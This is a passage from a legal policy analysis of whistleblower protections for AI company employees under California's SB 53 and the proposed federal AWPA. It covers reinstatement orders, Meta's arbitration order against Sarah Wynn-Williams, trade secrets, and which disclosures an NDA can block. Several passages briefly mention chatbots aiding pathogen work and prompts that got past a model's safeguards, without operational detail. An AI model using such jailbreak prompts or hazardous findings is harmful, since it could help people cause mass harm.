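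A temporary order can last until a court or agency decides the case, or until a date the judge sets. It doesn't protect an employee from discipline for conduct "unrelated to the claim of the retaliation". If she copied test logs to support her report, the company could call that an unrelated security breach, and she could answer that the copying was part of the report. The judge might have to settle this within a week of her return to work.

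Subdivision (i) prevents the company from suspending the order by appealing. Under California's usual rules, an appeal automatically suspends an injunction that compels someone to act, which would normally include an order to reinstate a worker. Without this exception, a company could delay the engineer's return to work for a year or more by appealing.

California normally requires a person who obtains a preliminary injunction to post security to cover the other side's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. SB 53 doesn't exempt employees from this requirement. A judge could set a small amount, but the company might ask for a large one if the order disrupted its work.

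### How a court read the older California law

SB 53's rule closely follows Labor Code sections 1102.61 and 1102.62, which apply to claims under section 1102.5. The Institute for Law & AI notes that employees SB 53 does not cover can still use those older sections if they report a breach of SB 53. Contractors cannot use SB 53's rule or the older sections.

California adopted the older rule in 2017. Goodwin's *California Retaliation Law Altered to Favor Employees* (2017), a law firm's note for employers, warned that a court might order a company to take back an employee and work with them for months while the case continued. Goodwin thought the employee could get the order "upon simply showing" reasonable cause.

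A California trial court took a stricter view in about 2020. In Lawzilla's *DeWayne Cassel v. Google LLC*, a Google employee said he had moved to California for one job and received another. He complained of fraud and discrimination, and said Google had retaliated by threatening to fire him, setting him up to fail and keeping him on leave. He wanted an order placing him in a new role that suited his qualifications and medical restrictions.

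The judge found no published decisions on the older rule and thought its wording ambiguous. Relief "shall be issued" on reasonable cause, which suggests that a judge has little choice, but it must also be "just and proper", which suggests discretion. A legislative committee's analysis of the 2017 bill helped to resolve this. The committee said that an employee would not have to prove irreparable harm and that the bill would make reinstatement orders "both faster and easier" to obtain.

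But the judge held that "reasonable cause" still meant a reasonable probability of winning, and that courts kept their usual discretion. Cassel failed on both counts. The judge accepted Google's evidence that it had put him on a performance plan because of real problems with his work. Cassel also wanted a different job from the one he held before the alleged retaliation, whereas the law aims to preserve the earlier position. Google was still paying him and would let him return to his old role, so the judge doubted that his treatment would frighten colleagues.

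The judge also refused to bar Google from future retaliation, because an injunction must be more specific than an instruction to obey the law. An engineer should therefore ask for a concrete order, such as one that restores her job or system permissions, or one that bars the company from suing her over a particular report.

Other judges don't have to follow this ruling, and part of it is out of date. The judge required Cassel to show that Google's explanation was a pretext. In 2022, according to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), the California Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. PPG* that employees suing under section 1102.5 don't have to show this. SB 53 likewise requires only that the report contributed to the dismissal, so an engineer should find it easier to show that she will probably win.

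The part about pay may still matter, because a frontier developer could suspend an engineer on full salary, cut off her access, and argue that she has suffered no harm that needs an urgent order. She would answer that Cassel, unlike her, could go back to his old job whenever he liked.

### Preliminary reinstatement under the AWPA

The AWPA has no injunction rule of its own. But the U.S. Senate text adopts the airline statute's complaint procedure, which is meant to provide a fast remedy. The department has 60 days to investigate, and if it finds reasonable cause to believe the employer retaliated, it must issue a preliminary order that includes reinstatement. The employer then has 30 days to object and ask for a hearing, but an objection doesn't suspend the reinstatement.

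This would be very useful to an engineer if she obtained such an order and her employer obeyed it. But OSHA rarely finds merit in complaints and has a record of missing deadlines, so she would be unlikely to obtain one quickly, or at all.

The employer may also refuse to obey a preliminary order. The statute lets the department or the worker go to court to enforce an order "issued under paragraph (3)", which covers final orders. Preliminary orders come under paragraph (2), so an employer can argue that no court has the power to enforce them. The worker can reply that Congress is unlikely to have kept reinstatement in force during an objection while leaving employers free to ignore it.

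Courts have not reliably accepted the worker's argument. Sarbanes-Oxley uses the same procedure, and in *Bechtel v. Competitive Technologies* (2006) the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, voted two to one to reverse a trial judge who had enforced an order to reinstate two executives. One judge in the majority thought that courts could not enforce preliminary orders at all, and the other thought that the department had not told the company enough about the evidence against it. ExxonMobil later refused to obey a 2022 order to take back two scientists, and a federal judge in New Jersey held that the court had no power to enforce it.

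If Congress added this procedure to the AWPA, the same dispute would arise over whether courts can enforce preliminary orders. Congress could avoid that by adding a sentence that allows courts to enforce them.

A worker who moves her case to federal court after 180 days can ask for an injunction there. The AWPA does not relax the ordinary four-part test, so she would have to prove irreparable harm after six months without her job, and the company could argue that she had managed without it so far.

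### Meta's emergency order against Sarah Wynn-Williams

Companies can ask for urgent orders too, and Meta got one in five days. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive who later called for a general ban on NDAs, signed a severance agreement in 2017 with a non-disparagement clause and an arbitration clause. In *SWW Complaint* (2026), which opened her lawsuit against Meta, she says she signed because she needed to keep health insurance for herself and her two children. Her memoir, *Careless People*, was due out on 11 March 2025.

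The fullest account of what followed is her own lawyers' filing, Selendy Gay's *Motion to Vacate Interim Arbitration Award and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Meta asked for emergency relief on 7 March. She did not attend the hearing on 11 March, and the arbitrator ruled the next day. Her lawyers say Meta sent notice only to an email address she had not used for years, although it knew of others that worked.

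The emergency arbitrator, Nicholas Gowen, found that Meta would probably win its claim under the non-disparagement clause. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that he also found Meta would suffer "immediate and irreparable loss" without an order. Meta told KQED that it had acted because the book's allegations were "false and defamatory", but it did not have to show that anything in the book was false because its claim rested on the contract.

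The order forbade her to make "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about Meta or to promote the book. She also had to retract earlier comments and, as far as she could, stop the book's distribution. It covered her lawyers as well. It did not stop her publisher, which had not signed an agreement with Meta, and the book became a bestseller.

Wynn-Williams asked Gowen to withdraw the order on 18 March 2025, and he refused on 31 March. According to Selendy Gay, Meta asked a second arbitrator, who was handling the full case, in March 2026 to fine her $1,500 for each of several alleged violations at public events. In April the second arbitrator warned that she would break the order if she voluntarily appeared anywhere when she should know that the book was on sale there and that her presence would probably help to sell it. In May she sat in silence on stage at the Hay Festival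 in Wales, and Meta asked for further penalties over that appearance.

In June she asked a federal court to cancel the order and halt the arbitration. Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir* reports that at an August hearing, Meta replied that she had agreed to arbitrate such disputes when she accepted a $780,000 payout. The arbitrator had scheduled a full hearing for October. According to Bot Mutiny, the Guardian reported in late November that she still could not discuss the book and that Meta called her lawsuit a ploy to sell more copies. The emergency order took five days to obtain and has now restricted her for nearly 21 months.

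Meta benefited in both cases because its loss from a critical book counted as irreparable harm and its employees' loss of their jobs did not. The two decisions can be reconciled, because wages have a known value and damage to a reputation is hard to price. But if judges and arbitrators keep applying the idea of irreparable harm this way, a company trying to silence someone will often get an urgent order more easily than a worker trying to keep her job.

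### Would an override have stopped the order?

Neither SB 53 nor the AWPA would free an AI researcher to publish a memoir. Britain's section 43J might not either, because an author who earns royalties would struggle to meet its condition about personal gain.

Wynn-Williams relies partly on a narrower federal law, the Ending Forced Arbitration of Sexual Assault and Sexual Harassment Act, which lets people with harassment claims refuse arbitration they agreed to before the dispute arose. She says two executives harassed her. Meta could argue that this dispute had already begun when she signed in 2017. Her lawyers answer that the relevant dispute is about what she disclosed years later. They also argue that the order violates the First Amendment, because no American court could have imposed such a broad ban on speech before deciding whether the speech was lawful.

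An override would matter more for what she told officials. Gowen refused to withdraw the order and, according to Selendy Gay, suggested that she could not talk informally with legislators because they might repeat her allegations in public. She testified before a Senate subcommittee nine days later. The AWPA's protection for reports to Congress doesn't depend on a formal hearing. A former AI researcher facing the same order over a dangerous model could argue that the order unlawfully altered her rights under the AWPA, though the bill's effect on contracts is uncertain.

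Even a clear override might not have prevented the first order, because Wynn-Williams was not at the hearing to raise it. Congress could require any company that seeks an urgent order against a current or former worker to show that the order would not restrict a protected disclosure. It could also require every such order to state plainly that it exempts reports to the government. Both rules would protect someone who never received the notice.

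### One dismissal under two laws

Suppose the engineer works in San Francisco, her report qualifies under both SB 53 and the AWPA, and the AWPA has become law. The dates are invented, on the assumption that she wins at each stage and officials act promptly. In practice she could use both laws at once, because the AWPA would leave SB 53 in force.

| Date in 2027 | Using only SB 53 | Using only the AWPA |
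|---|---|---|
| 1 March | She reports the failed test to the Attorney General. | The same |
| 5 March | The company dismisses her. | The same |
| 15 March | She sues in superior court and petitions for a temporary order. | She complains to the Department of Labor. |
| 22 March | A judge finds reasonable cause and orders the company to take her back. | The department is investigating. |
| 29 March | The company releases the model. She is at work and can see how it behaves. | The company releases the model. She has no access to it. |
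| April | The company appeals, but the order stays in force. | The department is still investigating. |
| 14 May | She is still at work. | The department meets its 60-day deadline and orders the company to take her back. |
| 11 June | She is still at work. | The company objects and refuses to comply. A court may say that it cannot enforce the order. |
| 13 September | The case continues towards trial. | If the department has made no final decision, she can sue in federal court and ask for an injunction under the ordinary test. |

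Under the AWPA, the first order in her favour comes 46 days after the release, and she may not be able to enforce it. If the judge in San Francisco followed the ruling in Cassel's case and found her evidence too weak, she would have to wait for trial under SB 53 as well.

If her contract contained clauses like Wynn-Williams's, the company could apply on 5 March for an emergency order to stop her from talking to the press. An arbitrator who worked as fast as Gowen would issue it on 10 March, five days before she filed anything.

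## Which secrets should a company still be able to protect?

A law that lets an engineer report a dangerous model also lets her reveal details about it, some of which others could use to cause harm. Legislators should weigh that harm in advance, because a judge who must rule on an urgent order within days is poorly placed to do so.

### The case for confidentiality

A model's weights are the clearest example of a secret a company should be able to protect. Anyone who obtains a copy can run the model and try to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take the copy back. LawAI warns that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let a company acquire a rival's weights and research secrets by hiring one employee with access to them. Developers would then have less reason to invest in research.

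SB 53 and the AWPA protect only disclosures on certain subjects to certain recipients, and trade secret law still applies to an employee who takes model weights to a competitor. She rarely needs the weights to report a danger, since she can describe what the model did. But neither SB 53 nor the AWPA defines how much material she may attach to a report. The EU's directive is clearer, since it requires her to reasonably believe that the disclosure is necessary to reveal the breach.

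A company also has good reason to keep a security flaw secret until it has fixed it. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups made this point in a letter included in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025). They quoted the governor's expert working group, which thought developers could safely publish general details of a model's risks but should be careful with specific vulnerabilities and notify whoever could fix them before disclosing them.

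SB 53 partly follows that advice. A developer may redact its published safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted versions for five years. The weakness is that the developer decides what to redact. An employee may be the only person willing to tell the state that a "security" redaction hides an embarrassing test result.

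Information about weapons is harder to handle, because the document that proves the danger may itself be dangerous. The committee's analysis describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers modified a drug-design system to reward toxicity. Within six hours, it had generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents. Legislators could understand the risk from that description, and they would have learned little more from a list of the molecules, which might have been very useful to someone planning to poison people.

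SB 53 exempts employees' reports to the Attorney General from public records requests, and the Attorney General must consider the risks to security and public safety before passing a report on. Only officials with a specific need to know may see companies' own assessments of the risks from using models internally, but that limit doesn't cover employees' reports. California's exemption also doesn't bind the federal agencies that employees may contact instead.

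The secrets in customers' data belong to the customers. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages without expecting an engineer to forward the conversation to a state lawyer. Whistleblowers can handle such data carelessly, as Charles Erhart did when he emailed customers' Social Security numbers to his mother. When a worker goes to the press, British courts must consider any duty of confidentiality the employer owes to others, but SB 53's whistleblower section and the AWPA have no similar rule.

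An engineer can usually remove names or report only totals. That may not be enough when the conversations are the evidence, as they could be in Gantt's example of an employee who learns that a model contributes to users' psychotic episodes. The employee could give a regulator a few redacted conversations, and the regulator could demand the rest if it has the power to.

Companies can also argue that secrecy makes internal debate more candid. Safety work depends on people voicing worries they can't yet prove. If any message might end up with the Attorney General, managers may invite fewer people to meetings and write less down. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, told clients in June 2025 that the AWPA would require better procedures for preserving Slack messages, emails and other material about AI concerns. Staff who know their messages may become evidence will probably write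 more cautiously.

Neither SB 53 nor the AWPA specifically protects internal debate, though a colleague's speculation in a meeting will seldom give an employee reasonable grounds for a report. Gag clauses may encourage less candour than companies suppose, because AI workers already hold back in meetings for fear of damaging their reputations. A company can reasonably object that publishing colleagues' remarks under their names would discourage candour, but that concern does little to justify blocking a confidential report that a model failed a test.

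### Safer ways to pass on a secret

Much of this conflict would disappear if the government could receive secrets safely. LawAI recommends a designated office or hotline for AI disclosures, and notes that Congress has often told agencies to set up reporting processes under transport safety laws. It suggests the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security for this role, if the bureau continues to collect reports from frontier developers. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, add that without such a process, officials may have no clear chain of command for handling a report and may ignore it.

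California's Attorney General already runs a whistleblower hotline for possible violations of law and of companies' duties to shareholders, investors and employees. According to the committee's analysis, officials must keep the caller's identity and information confidential during the initial review. But to handle reports of AI dangers, the state would also need technical specialists and a secure way to receive files.

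LawAI suggests that if companies worry about their trade secrets, lawmakers could protect only those reports of danger that go to a designated office. This would reassure companies, but an engineer who called the police about an imminent attack could lose her protection. A better rule would let her describe a danger to any agency and require a secure channel only for hazardous files.

A law could also protect an employee who copies documents, but only those she reasonably needs to support her report. This would cover the log of a failed test but not the almost 11 gigabytes that Mary Cafasso copied. Companies might prefer that employees copy nothing and tell the regulator where to look. That would keep copies from leaking, but the company could delete the files before the regulator obtained them, so it would work only if the company had a duty to preserve them and the regulator could demand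 them quickly.

Companies could also be more open about what they keep secret. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have made developers publish any limits on what outside assessors could tell the public or the government, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis. Readers of a safety assessment would then have known whether a contract had restricted the assessors.

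### Officials only, or the public too?

The case for protecting only reports to officials rests on the premises that nobody can undo publication and that officials can deal with a danger without making it public. If both are true, telling a newspaper adds risk and achieves little. Bullock and Arnold think the AWPA sensibly limits its protection for reports of danger to disclosures inside the company or to appropriate officials, which excludes the media and watchdog groups. Wilson and colleagues make a similar distinction for trade secrets, which they say AI whistleblowers may share with oversight bodies but not with the public.

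The case for the press is that officials may be unable or unwilling to act. In California, this is a serious problem when a danger involves no violation of the law. The Institute for Law & AI finds that the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear powers to make companies change their behaviour, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. The Attorney General's mandate is also unclear. An engineer could therefore make a protected report to officials who can do nothing about it. Media coverage can still put pressure on a company. Sayidali and colleagues credit it for OpenAI's retreat over its exit agreements.

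If a state created a capable office with the power to delay a dangerous release, there would be less reason to protect disclosures to the press. Until then, protecting only reports to officials leaves employees dependent on institutions that legislators have not yet created.

Britain and the EU already protect disclosures to the press under certain conditions, and American legislators could adapt this approach to AI. They might let an employee go public if she has reported the danger to an agency and received no adequate response within 30 days, rather than the EU's usual three months. She could skip the wait if a dangerous release was imminent.

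An employee who reports a danger to an agency may find it hard to tell whether the agency has failed to act. It might be investigating quietly, and a news story could warn the company. The law could therefore require the agency to tell her by a deadline whether it is acting, and let it extend the deadline once if it gives a reason. Even after the deadline, the law should override the gag clause only for what the public needs to know to judge the danger. She could tell a reporter that the model gave usable instructions for making a toxin, but not what the instructions were.

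### Illegality, danger or catastrophe

Employers generally want the law to protect only disclosures about illegal acts. The trade groups that called SB 53's danger standard too subjective argue in their letter that existing whistleblower laws deliberately focus on illegal acts so that everyone knows what they cover. Fisher Phillips similarly warns employers of complaints about allegedly biased algorithms, inadequate safeguards and "other subjective concerns." Employers can fairly say that a law-abiding company should be able to rely on its contracts, and that legislators rather than individual employees should decide which risks are unacceptable.

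But with a new technology, it's often unclear what is illegal. Bullock and Arnold give the example of Napster, a file-sharing service founded in 1999, whose legality was uncertain at first. By the time courts had ruled on it, new sites were using slightly different technology. Lower courts found those sites legal, but the Supreme Court reversed those rulings in 2005. An engineer who learns of a failed safety test can't wait six years to find out whether she may report it. An illegality test would also still expose companies to some of the complaints that Fisher Phillips mentions, since a biased hiring algorithm may break discrimination law.

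The working group's draft report seemed to suggest protecting reports of danger only if the company had broken its own policies. Bullock and Arnold objected that this would discourage companies from adopting strong policies. SB 53 has a milder form of this problem because it requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks but sets no particular standards for those frameworks. Employees of a company with a vague framework therefore have less to report.

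Supporters of a catastrophe test can argue that only enormous harm justifies overriding a promise of secrecy, and that a numerical threshold is clearer than a word like "substantial." But the number is somewhat arbitrary. SB 53's threshold was more than 100 deaths or serious injuries in July 2025 and more than 50 by September. Even with a number, an employee has to estimate how many people a possible event would kill or seriously injure.

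SB 53's list of catastrophic risks also excludes some obvious dangers. LawAI gives the hypothetical example of safety tests showing that a model provides extremely effective guidance on building conventional explosives and using them in terrorist attacks. SB 53 does not list conventional explosives among its weapons, so the danger would not qualify as a catastrophic risk if people carried out the attacks, however many victims there were.

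A "substantial and specific danger" test would cover the explosives even if no one had been killed. The Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 174/15* already applies this wording to Illinois employers in every industry.

The wording is less vague than employers suggest, because a general fear of AI would not meet it. Fisher Phillips itself notes that the AWPA would not protect disclosures that are intentionally false or made in bad faith.

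The objection still has some force. Two competent engineers can disagree about how much danger a test result indicates. The law would protect the one who raised the alarm even if she was wrong, as long as her belief was reasonable. Legislators must decide whether to accept some false alarms to avoid missing real dangers.

The harm from a false alarm depends on who hears it. An official can ask the company for an explanation and close the file, while a newspaper story can drive away customers before the company has answered. A sensible law would protect reports to officials about illegal conduct or a substantial and specific danger, and set stricter conditions for disclosing a danger to the public.

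### Criticism that reveals no secret

An NDA can protect information that loses its value once people know it. There is a good argument for treating a non-disparagement clause more strictly, because it can't protect that value when the facts are already public.

Companies have reasons for such clauses. They may have paid a departing employee for her promise, or both sides may want to end a bitter dispute rather than continue it in the press. An insider's opinion can also reveal a secret indirectly. If a member of the bioweapons testing team says she would never have released the model, readers may assume she has seen a bad result.

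An NDA can already cover a remark that reveals a confidential result, and defamation law covers false statements of fact. A non-disparagement clause also suppresses honest opinions about public facts. Those opinions are valuable because someone who has run safety tests is more likely than an outsider to notice what is missing from a published safety report. One Google DeepMind employee who opposed the company's ban on criticism said that AI is "really consequential" and "changing really fast," according to International Business Times.

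Legislators could therefore void any clause that stops workers from criticising an AI company's products or conduct, whoever hears the criticism and whether or not it concerns a danger. NDAs would stay in force except for protected disclosures. A narrower rule, limited to criticism about safety, would probably be easier to pass but might not cover Sofia Liguori's moral objections to Google's military contracts. An exception is easier to justify when both sides have lawyers and are settling an existing dispute, though a ban on personal attacks would usually be enough to prevent further conflict.

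### Two test disclosures

Suppose the engineer sends a state regulator the full report of a bioweapons evaluation. The report shows that the model gave accurate help with a dangerous pathogen, and includes the model's answers and the prompts that got past its safeguards. The report could be hazardous. The committee's analysis describes a classroom exercise at MIT in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour and obtained detailed protocols for making them.

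Suppose she instead tells a newspaper only that the company skipped a safety test it had publicly promised to run. The table shows whether different laws would override her NDA.

| What the law covers | Full report to a regulator | Skipped test to a newspaper |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal conduct, officials only | Only if the report shows a violation | No |
| Serious danger, officials only | Yes | No |
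| Catastrophe, officials only | Yes, if the possible harm is large enough | No |
| Illegal conduct, with the press allowed on conditions | Only if the report shows a violation | Yes, if the promise was legally binding and she meets the conditions |
| Serious danger, with the press allowed on conditions | Yes | Probably not, because a missing test doesn't show a danger |
| Catastrophe, with the press allowed on conditions | Yes, if the possible harm is large enough | No |
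| A ban on non-disparagement clauses alone | No | No, though she could criticise the company once the fact was public |

The regulator probably needs the full report. With only a summary, it couldn't check whether the test was realistic, and the company could accuse her of leaving out favourable results. But a copy in an ordinary email inbox might leak, so she could send a summary first and send the full report through a secure channel when the regulator's specialists asked for it. If no secure channel existed, the specialists could read the report at the company's offices, provided they had the power to demand access. The law should still protect her if she sends everything at once because the company is about to release the model.

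Telling the newspaper about the skipped test would not help someone build a weapon and would do little to help a competitor. Yet SB 53 could protect her only when she sends the hazardous report to the Attorney General, not when she tells a reporter about the test. If the promise to run the test was part of a large frontier developer's safety framework, skipping it would violate SB 53, and any employee could report the violation to a government agency, but she could still breach her NDA by telling the newspaper.

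A danger test alone wouldn't help her, because nobody ran the safety test and she has no result to show. That is a good reason to cover illegal conduct as well. But if the company had made its promise only in a blog post, breaking it might not be illegal.

Legislators could fill this gap by letting employees reveal that a company has broken a public safety promise. Companies might respond by promising less, as Bullock and Arnold warned about the working group's draft. They should have less reason to do so if employees can also report dangers and illegal conduct unrelated to any promise. Companies also make safety promises to win trust, and they would lose some of that trust if they stopped.

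The engineer should not have to wait 30 days to reveal a skipped test. A wait gives officials time to deal with a danger before the public learns of it, but nobody could misuse the information she is revealing. If the company has a good explanation, such as having replaced the test with a better one, it can give it to the same newspaper.
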